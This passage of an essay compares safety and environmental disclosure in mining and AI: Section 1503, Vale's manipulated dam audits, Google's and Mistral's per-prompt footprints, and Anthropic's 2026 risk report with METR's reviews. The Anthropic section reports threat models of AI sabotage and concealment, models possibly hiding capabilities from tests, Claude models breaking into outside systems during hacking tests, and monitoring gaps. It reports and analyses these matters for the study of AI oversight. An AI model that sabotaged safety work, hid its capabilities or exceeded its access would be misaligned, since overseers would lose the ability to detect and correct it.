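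The requirement has had opponents for most of its existence. In November 2017 a House of Representatives committee approved a bill to repeal it, according to Mondaq's *House Finance Committee Approves Legislation to Repeal Dodd-Frank Act Mine Safety Disclosure*, but the bill did not become law. More recently, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested moving mine safety disclosures from quarterly reports to stand-alone filings, as BigLaw Reporter's *SEC seeks feedback on proposed changes to company disclosure requirements* describes. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* mentions two candidates, Form 8-K and Form SD. If the study is right, the choice matters a good deal, because investors watch for 8-Ks but few read Form SD, which is more specialised. Moving the records to Form SD would return them to roughly their position before 2010.

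### Listed owners and unlikely accidents

The study of Section 1503 shows that listed owners improved relative to others, but not that their mines were safer to begin with. Other evidence suggests that they were not. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American coal mines and examined what happened when a mine passed from private to public ownership, either because a listed company bought it or because its owner went public. They compared each mine with itself, which held the type of coal and the natural ventilation constant.

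Safety violations rose sharply after the change, mostly in what the inspectorate classes as low-probability hazards, where an accident is possible but unlikely. Those violations rose by nearly 57%. Gilje and Wittry found no evidence that listed companies took on more of the hazards most likely to cause an accident. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%, which they estimate added almost $3.2 million a year to profit at the average mine. The mines with the largest productivity gains were also the ones where violations increased. Deaths rose too, to several times the sample average, but they are so rare that this estimate is much less certain than the others.

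They argue that when the price of coal falls, the owner of a private mine knows the manager is not to blame, but shareholders of a large listed company find it harder to tell bad luck from bad management. The listed company's managers are therefore under pressure to keep output up, and one way to do this is to accept a risk that will probably never materialise. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. In a separate test, violations at listed companies' mines increased after the nearest inspection office moved further away, with no such increase at privately owned mines.

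Only 68 of the 1,411 owners in the sample were ever public, and companies choose which mines to buy, so the findings need some caution. They are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues, and Gilje and Wittry describe them as an extension of that work, since listed owners seem to bear more safety risk even though disclosure has made accidents more expensive for them. This gives some reason to doubt that a stock-market listing would make AI developers more careful. Shareholders can easily see whether a model came out on time and how much it earned, but not whether the developer accepted a slightly higher chance of disaster to release it, and most of the time no disaster will occur to reveal that risk.

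### Why the mine records were usable

Section 1503 drew on good data. The Mine Act of 1977 requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, according to Keller and Heckman's *SEC Unveils New Dodd-Frank Mine Safety Disclosure Requirements*. Under the text of the Act on GovInfo, inspectors checking for violations or imminent danger may not give anyone advance notice. The citations in a company's annual report are therefore a government inspector's findings, which the company only copies, and anyone could find an omission by checking MSHA's website.

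MSHA also applies the same definitions to every company. It calculates injury rates per 200,000 hours of work, about the yearly total for 100 full-time employees, so a mine with 50 workers can be compared with one that has 500. Gilje and Wittry could use almost four decades of records that covered listed and private companies in the same form. MSHA's *By the Numbers* warns that citation counts can fall later because a company may contest a citation and have it struck out, but companies cannot set their own definition of a citation.

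Finally, the SEC requires companies to report figures separately for every mine with its own MSHA number, and they may not group mines together (Mondaq, 2012). An average over 30 mines can look respectable even when one of them is at imminent risk of an explosion. However, a company need not report citations that inspectors issue to independent contractors working at its mine. An AI developer that hired outside firms to test its models or label its data could benefit from a similar exemption.

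AI has no equivalent of a mine inspectorate. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but only by agreement with the developers. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate a general-purpose model, but it does not set up routine unannounced visits. Most of what the public knows about a particular model's hazards comes from tests that its developer ran or commissioned.

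Definitions are weaker still, because each developer largely designs its own hazard tests and changes them from one model to the next. Developers often have good reason to change a test, since one that every new model passes or fails is no longer informative, but the changes prevent readers from following a trend as they can with injuries at a mine. California now requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, which at least gives those incidents a legal definition. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if AI has not become more dangerous. They also lack a measure of use comparable to hours worked, so readers cannot tell whether fifty reported incidents is alarming, as it would be for a model with a thousand users, or remarkably few, as it would be for one with a hundred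 million.

AI does better on the third condition. Developers usually publish a system card for each major model, which is a natural equivalent of reporting mine by mine. Unlike a coal seam, though, a model can change after its card is published, because the developer may update it or give it new tools.

Copying Section 1503 for AI would therefore not have the effect it had in mining. The rule put into investor filings numbers that an inspectorate had spent decades learning to produce. For AI, someone would have to produce the numbers first. Requiring developers to include their existing test results in investor filings would give more prominence to figures that the developers had defined, measured and selected themselves, which is close to what Vale did with its dams.

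### Vale's stability certificates

Mining produces large quantities of tailings, a mixture of crushed rock and water left after the ore is removed, which companies store behind dams. Vale's dam at Brumadinho, which held waste from an iron ore mine in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, failed on 25 January 2019. Vale had already experienced such a failure in 2015, when another dam in the same state, owned by its joint venture with the mining company BHP, collapsed and killed 19 people.

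Before the Brumadinho dam collapsed, Vale assured investors in its sustainability reports and other public filings that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating its dams, and that 100% of them had been certified stable. In April 2022 the SEC (2022) charged the company with misleading investors. It alleged that from 2016 onwards Vale had manipulated several safety audits and obtained numerous stability certificates by fraud, and that it had known for years that the Brumadinho dam fell short of internationally recognised safety standards. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022).

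The 100% figure may have been correct as a count of certificates. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the Brumadinho dam as stable in 2018, months before it collapsed. The SEC's complaint concerned how Vale obtained its certificates and what it knew when it cited them. An investor reading the sustainability report could not tell whether a certificate reflected an engineer's honest opinion or pressure from the client.

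The Vale case is a problem for anyone who hopes that assurance will make multi-capital reports trustworthy. Vale could point to outside experts, and anyone checking for a valid certificate would have found one. But Vale chose and paid those experts, whereas an MSHA inspector does not depend on the mine for the next contract. An AI developer could likewise report truthfully that outside evaluators had reviewed all of its models before release, without disclosing how long the evaluators had, whether they could see what they asked to see, or whether the developer had dropped an earlier, stricter evaluator.

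### What the SEC could punish

Vale settled the case in March 2023. It agreed to pay $55.9 million, a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). The settlement, which needed court approval, would also permanently bar Vale from violating the main federal securities laws. Because the parties settled, the SEC did not have to prove its allegations about the audits at trial.

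The settlement was small compared with the disaster's other financial costs. The SEC said the collapse had wiped more than $4 billion off Vale's market value. It also said Vale had raised over $1 billion in American debt markets while allegedly hiding the risk, and the settlement was less than 6% of that sum. In 2021 Vale had agreed to pay about $7 billion in a reparations deal with the authorities in Minas Gerais. Compared with a bill of that size, the prospect of a securities penalty probably would not have changed many decisions about the dam.

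Still, the case showed that the SEC would treat statements in a sustainability report as statements to investors if the company's securities traded in New York, as Vale's did. No American rule had required Vale to publish such a report about Brazilian dams, and Section 1503 did not apply to them because MSHA inspects only American mines. An SEC official said that companies should answer for material misrepresentations in environmental and social disclosures "just as they would for any other material misrepresentations". Private investors had filed civil suits several years before the SEC did, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse* (2022).

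For a listed AI developer, this means that a false account of its safety testing can be a securities violation even if the account was voluntary. A false statement in Anthropic's prospectus could be one too. American law also forbids fraud in private sales of shares, so the difference between listed and private companies is one of degree. But a private developer has fewer investors with standing to object, may tell them things in confidence that the public never sees, and does not have to file periodic reports that outsiders can compare with later events.

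Liability works best on definite statements. A lawyer can check whether "100 percent of our dams are certified" is true or misleading, but courts tend to dismiss claims based on general remarks about taking safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A cautious legal department may therefore decide to say less or to say it more vaguely, so the threat of punishment could easily make a voluntary safety report worse. Section 1503 avoids this problem by requiring the company to report the numbers.

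The other weakness is timing, since the SEC brought its case more than three years after the collapse. If the dam had held, the alleged manipulation might never have come to light, and Vale would have gone on reporting that 100% of its dams were certified stable.

### Investors ask about each dam

After the Brumadinho collapse, some shareholders concluded that they did not know enough about the dams owned by companies they had invested in. In April 2019 a group of institutional investors, led by the Church of England Pensions Board and the Council on Ethics of Sweden's national pension funds, began writing to listed mining, oil and gas companies about their tailings. They eventually contacted more than 700 companies and asked each to publish answers to about 20 questions on every tailings dam it had, including dams no longer in use, and to have its chief executive or chair sign the answers.

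The questions covered each dam's location, height and construction method, the volume it held, the date of its last independent expert review, and the damage a collapse would do. Companies also had to say whether a dam had ever failed to be confirmed or certified as stable, even if they had since fixed the problem. They had to answer for each dam separately and could no longer give a single percentage for the whole business. Residents of villages below some of the dams could read the answers.

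A little under half of the companies replied, but more than 40 of the 50 largest mining companies did. The replies went into a free public database in January 2020. Researchers led by Daniel Franks at the University of Queensland later analysed 1,743 of the facilities. Companies had reported that about 10% of these had a notable stability problem at some point in their history. The figure was about 18% for upstream dams, which, like the one at Brumadinho, are raised in stages on top of the waste itself.

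These admissions are striking because the industry's best-known company had recently been reporting 100%. The campaign had no legal power, so it relied on large shareholders asking every company the same questions, and on big companies' embarrassment at being among the few that had not replied. The companies wrote their own answers, with no inspectorate to check them, and state-owned or family-owned mines could ignore the letter because the pension funds held none of their shares. It is too early to say whether the answers have prevented any collapses, because serious dam failures are so rare that an improvement could take decades to show.

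AI developers would be easier to question in one way, because there are few of them. Investors could ask each one how many days of testing the final version of every released model had, and whether anyone responsible for safety advised against the release. As shareholders, pension funds could ask Anthropic or SpaceX these questions. OpenAI's investors could ask too, but they would be under no pressure to publish the answers.

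### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

The official figures below, from MSHA's *At a Glance*, cover American coal mines by fiscal year. They show why this kind of reporting suits injuries but not disasters.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 15 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.73 |

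The injury rate barely moves from year to year, so a change of 13% would stand out. Deaths vary much more. They fell by four-fifths in 2020 and then quadrupled in 2021, which is not good evidence that mines had become four times as dangerous. The rates for 2025 imply roughly 1,600 injuries that year. A rule that prevented 13% of them would spare about 200 people, but the same percentage reduction in deaths would save less than one life a year. That effect would take a very long time to detect statistically.

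A tailings dam is a more extreme case. An accurate count of people killed by the Brumadinho dam would have been zero for every year through 2018. Some AI harms, such as fraud and bad medical advice, are like injuries in a mine, because they happen often and someone could in principle count them. Others, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, are more like the dam's collapse, and a developer's clean record so far is little evidence of whether they will happen.

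Rare disasters can be preceded by recorded warnings. At Upper Big Branch, government inspectors had issued 600 citations, which anyone could have read before the explosion. At Brumadinho, if the SEC was right, the warnings were in audits that Vale was able to manipulate. AI developers mostly control the results of their own hazard tests, as Vale did with its audits. Those results are also harder to interpret than mining records. Mining engineers have investigated enough explosions and collapses to know that methane and waterlogged tailings are dangerous, but there have not been enough AI disasters to show which test results precede one.

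## Google and Mistral: reporting energy, water and carbon

AI developers have come closest to capital reporting with natural capital, the air, water and other parts of nature that a business uses or affects. This is because litres and kilowatt-hours are standard units, whereas each developer designs its own hazard tests. In the summer of 2025, Google and the French developer Mistral AI each published an estimate of the carbon emitted and water used when a chatbot answers one request. Google's carbon figure was 0.03 grams and Mistral's was 1.14 grams, 38 times as much. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in emissions, but much of it comes from what each company chose to count.

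### How Google built its estimate

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power drawn by the machines that run Google's Gemini chatbot. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

The specialised AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh. Ordinary processors and memory in the same computers added 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for a surge in traffic added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other data-centre overheads added another 0.02 Wh. Earlier studies had often measured only the AI chips, under favourable conditions. Google used a broader, less flattering method. The narrower one would have given 0.10 Wh, which the company called "an optimistic scenario at best".

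The researchers left out the energy used to train the models. They also excluded users' phones and laptops, and the networks outside Google's data centres, because Google does not control them.

A company can convert its electricity use into emissions by either of two standard methods. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the company uses power, which for Google in 2024 were 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The market-based method credits the company for clean electricity it has contracted to buy, which lowered Google's figure to 94 grams. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based method, so the prompt's 0.24 Wh produced about 0.023 grams. They added 0.010 grams, mostly for manufacturing the hardware, and rounded the total to 0.03. The location-based method would give about 0.09 grams for the same prompt.

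The published median is the average energy per prompt for one of the several models, of different sizes, that answer Gemini prompts. To find that model, the researchers calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and identified the one that handled the prompt in the middle of the distribution. They preferred a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would raise a plain average.

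### How Mistral built its analysis

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2, then one of the company's main models. Such an analysis adds up a product's effects from the manufacture of its equipment onwards. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the analysis with support from ADEME, the French government's environment agency. Two other consultancies reviewed it. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), no major generative AI company had published audited results of this scope before.

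Mistral used location-based emissions and included the manufacture of servers. It approximated the footprint of making the chips because no reliable inventory existed. It also measured the depletion of metals and minerals, in equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 400-token response from the Le Chat assistant (a token is a word or part of one) |
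| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Location-based |
| Hardware manufacture | Included for carbon | Included |
| Training | Excluded | Reported separately: 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water |

Using location-based emissions for Google's estimate would cut the carbon gap from a factor of 38 to about 12. The remaining gap could come from more efficient chips, smaller models, shorter answers or counting less of the supply chain, but neither company published enough detail to show how much each contributed.

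Mistral describes its figure of 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training, but also as the model's impact "after 18 months of usage". A reader can't tell how much of it came from training and how much from answering users.

### From one prompt to a year of prompts

In October 2026 the chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google has not said how many prompts they send. Suppose that each sends five text prompts a day, every one at the 2025 median:

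- 1 billion users × 5 prompts × 365 days = 1.825 trillion prompts a year
- × 0.24 Wh = 0.44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy
- × 0.03 g = about 55,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
- × 0.26 mL = about 475 million litres of water

That energy is about 1% of the 44 TWh that Alphabet used in 2025. The share would be 0.2% at one prompt a day and 10% at fifty. All three shares are consistent with what Google has published about a single prompt.

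Even if the number of prompts were known, multiplying it by the median would give the wrong total. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth, harder prompt uses 5 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh. Ten times the median is 2.4 Wh, but the ten prompts used 7.16 Wh. A median fairly describes a typical user's request, but the effect on natural capital depends on the total, including the requests that use the most energy.

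Google publishes some usage data, but in units other than prompts. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that outside software was sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models. A reader therefore has user counts, token counts and per-prompt figures for energy, water and carbon, but no way to combine them.

Company totals suggest how much the median leaves out. *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025. A billion people would each have to send about 137 more prompts a day, at 0.24 Wh per prompt, to account for the extra 12 TWh. Most of the growth almost certainly came from other things, such as training, images, video, AI in web search, work for cloud customers, and prompts that use much more energy than the median.

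At 1.14 grams of emissions per response, Mistral's Le Chat would have to give about 18 billion responses to match the 20,400 tonnes reported for training. Mistral suggested that developers could be required to disclose the footprint of training and of a single response. Under its suggestion, they could keep private the share of the total that comes from use, which depends on how many responses they serve.

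### The dispute over Google's boundary

Google's best-known critics are Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao of the research site Digiconomist. Their main objection is that Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations consume to generate the electricity (Neowin, *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*). Google can't easily defend the omission by saying it doesn't run power stations, because its carbon estimate includes their emissions. Journalists, including Mukherjee (2026) in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, were still raising the point more than a year later.

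ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Ren puts the full figure at about 50 millilitres per prompt. Google called this research "flawed" and said general assumptions are adequate for rough estimates but hinder precise comparison.

Power-station water cannot explain most of the difference. A 0.24 Wh prompt would consume 50 millilitres only if power stations used about 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, around 180 times what Google's data centres use for cooling. A few litres is more realistic. At an assumed 3 litres, the prompt would consume about 1 millilitre in total, nearly four times Google's figure but a small fraction of Ren's. Elsworth and colleagues trace the estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres to a study of GPT-3, a much older model, and the change in models probably explains more of the difference than the boundary does.

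PC Gamer reports that the critics also faulted Google for comparing its median with their averages, not publishing the figures behind the median, and leaving out image and video generation. They wanted Google to use the actual energy mix supplying its facilities instead of market-based emissions. These criticisms are fair, but the charge that Google was hiding information is weaker. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley objects to the implication of deliberate concealment. Google's paper states that the water figure is for cooling and gives both emission factors, so anyone can redo the carbon calculation with the higher one.

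### Disclosures in 2026

The choice between the two carbon methods has a much larger effect on the company's totals. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's main environmental figures for 2025 in June 2026, and its *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives emissions from purchased energy as 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. Clean-energy purchases reduced the market-based figure by 93% in North America but by 16% in Asia and the Pacific. A global total doesn't show this regional difference, which would interest people who live near the power stations.

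EY provided limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination, and only for the figures on its list. The list does not include the per-prompt estimate, so the number ordinary users are most likely to have heard has had less checking than the totals EY reviewed. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still cites the 2025 reductions per prompt, with a note that nobody has independently verified them.

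In EY's schedule, Alphabet cites business confidentiality as its reason for combining emissions from making capital goods, which include servers and data centres, with emissions from customers' use of its products. The combined figure was 9 million tonnes, almost half of all its reported emissions on the market-based method. Alphabet says that product use is a minor part, so combining the figures hides little, but the integrated reporting framework's exemption for competitive harm would allow much larger omissions.

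Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use grew by 37% in 2025, its emissions by 18% and its water consumption by 34%. Yet Google had reported a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt over the year to May 2025. Both can be true because a company can use much less energy per answer while running far more computing. The web page for Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) highlights six figures, including 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions and flood forecasts covering 2 billion people, but none shows an increase in the company's own footprint.

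Mistral promised in 2025 to update its figures, but it does not seem to have published a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 4, which it released in October 2026. The old results are a poor guide to the new model. Mistral had found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size, but it is unclear whether Large 4's size should be counted as its 1 trillion total parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the 49 billion it uses at a time.

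Amazon reported that its emissions rose by more than 16% in 2025 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*), but Joshi notes that it stopped disclosing its electricity use several years ago. Barrett (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* that Meta is reconsidering the goal as AI pushes up its emissions. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what the figure covered.

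*New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), from the small Swedish provider Berget AI, describes a free method for calculating the location-based emissions of each request. A typical request to the open model Kimi K3 emits about 0.4 grams in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas on identical hardware. Berget benefits from this comparison because it sells computing in Sweden, but it is still useful to a buyer.

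### Why they disclosed

Being listed on a stock market explains little about how much these companies disclose. Mistral, a private company, published more about a single model than Google did, and Amazon withholds its electricity use even though it is listed. Alphabet's shareholders haven't pushed hard as a group either. Proposals for more disclosure on climate and water failed at its 2026 annual meeting, according to ESG Dive.

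Customers seem to have been a stronger influence on Mistral. It said that businesses need such figures to compare models and to meet their own reporting obligations, and it urged public bodies to consider a model's size and efficiency when buying. It also hoped to shape a future standard, which is easier for a company that has already published its results. Google had reason to correct public estimates, since its researchers stressed that many were well above its own figure of 0.24 Wh.

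Local opposition may soon give developers a stronger reason to disclose. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, and notes that Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted new ones. A developer that needs planning permission has a financial reason to show that it uses little water. California also now requires companies with large revenues to disclose their emissions, whether they are public or private. Where developers disclose nothing, outsiders make estimates, as the Sustainable AI Group began doing in September 2026 for models whose owners keep the details secret.

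### Could good environmental data crowd out safety?

Nobody seems to have tested whether environmental reporting draws attention away from AI safety. The nearest argument is about distraction within environmental reporting. The Decoder calls Google's television comparison "classic PR" because it directs readers to the little energy one prompt uses and away from the billions of prompts that people send.

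A report on all six capitals could have a similar problem. A developer might fill ten pages with assured carbon and water figures, then write one vague paragraph about whether its safety staff still trust the release process. Readers could easily assume that the paragraph was prepared as carefully as the figures. Scoring reports on their level of detail, as some South African studies did, would lead to the same mistake.

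The South African evidence also gives some reason to doubt that measurable subjects always get more coverage. Large companies' performance sections covered natural capital less than any other capital, although carbon and water were no harder to measure there. The people who meter data centres also seldom test models, so better environmental data need not take time from safety work. The danger seems greatest where a single score or prize covers the whole report, because a developer could then make up for weak safety disclosure with more detail on water.

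The choice of statistic would matter at least as much for safety as it does for energy. If a developer reported only that its ten models were tested for a median of 30 days, readers might not learn that the most capable one was tested for five.

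## Anthropic: a risk report and a share prospectus in the same year

Safety has no standard unit like the litre or the kilowatt-hour, so a developer reporting on it has to argue a case as well as publish measurements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for two audiences in 2026. In August it published a risk report for people who want to know how dangerous its models are, and in October it filed a prospectus for potential investors. Neither document follows the six capitals, but together they disclose several safety-relevant costs that a table of benchmark scores would leave out.

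### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and describes the situation as of 15 July. Its 186 pages cover three threats: misaligned models, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

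Under Anthropic's definition, a model is misaligned if something in its internal processing could affect its output and a fully informed person would consider that processing unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. The estimate covers only catastrophic harm, and the main worry is a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including a model distorting safety research or hiding a weakness in code for a later model to exploit. The estimate mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

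Anthropic splits the risk into three parts and treats each as a product of three quantities:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate of the danger | Chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
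| Unknown, severe, and present across a broad range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the equation is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it.

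Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out serious sabotage without leaving signs that its staff or monitoring systems would notice. If that is right, the absence of such signs is good evidence that the models are not dangerously misaligned. Anthropic bases this view largely on tests, in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the view is probably correct for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them.

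An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned across a broad range of situations, and that safeguards would fail to stop 40% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.8% of the harm the model could do without safeguards. If models are better at concealment than Anthropic believes, both percentages rise, because its staff are more likely to have missed the misalignment and less likely to catch the sabotage. At 10% and 90%, the expected harm is 9%, about eleven times as much. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

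Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", which Anthropic gave in February. In August it chose "low" because it had become less certain, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

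These incidents cast doubt on Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to attempt sabotage many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until it went looking for them, after an incident at another developer. The break-ins were not attempts at catastrophe, but the models were not trying to hide them either, which makes it more worrying that nobody noticed sooner.

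### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the most serious disclosure in the company's report concerns biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

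Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message that people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. The lapse may therefore have done no harm, but it is a good example of a safety-relevant loss. A procedure for blocking dangerous requests is intellectual capital, and Anthropic's did not work on one of its main channels for eleven months.

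Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. Developers read this reasoning to see what a model is planning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it even when it doesn't reflect the model's plans, and the developer then loses a way of checking on the model. Other lapses in the report include training on misaligned behaviour and leaving AI agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

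Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but now welcomes them, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, including some alarming things. This view assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst.

### METR agrees, for different reasons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and examines developers' safety claims, reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right and the risk in July 2026 was low.

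They reached this view mainly because the models had limited capabilities and probably could not have caused a catastrophe even if they had been misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make its models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

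The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating will last. Good safeguards may still work on the next model, but limited capability is only a temporary protection because Anthropic's business is making models more capable. Limited capability is also not a capital that Anthropic has built up, and the company is working hard to overcome it. The review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the date the report describes.

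The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the rating, but they changed the reasoning behind it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it, but the omission made the company look better by giving readers of the public version too high an opinion of its monitoring.

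An earlier review had a similar result. METR (2026) examined the February risk report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its rating of "very low". That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

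### When the reviewer cannot show the evidence

METR had much more access for its next piece of work, but could publish less of what it saw. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

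METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The integrated reporting framework's exemption for competitive harm would allow the same omissions without requiring anyone to explain how much of the conclusion depended on them.

Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. This matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Another competent reviewer who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

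For this reason, Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing AI developers. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that everyone can read. AI developers make no standard safety claims that anyone could check this way, and there is no settled method of measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop such standards from private judgements. Anthropic still has a serious reason for redacting. If rivals learned how to speed up their research, they might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which would itself reduce safety.

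Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. The criticism about authority is the stronger one. METR could publish the October review only because Anthropic chose not to veto it. But a reviewer controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate", and Anthropic requested only minor changes to wording and method.

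METR also helped without needing any authority, because Anthropic found the set of transcripts containing the fourth break-in while assembling material to send to METR. A company may examine its records more carefully when it has to hand them to an outsider.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its trustees decide whether the redactions meet the second condition.

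### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of roughly $79 billion before fees.

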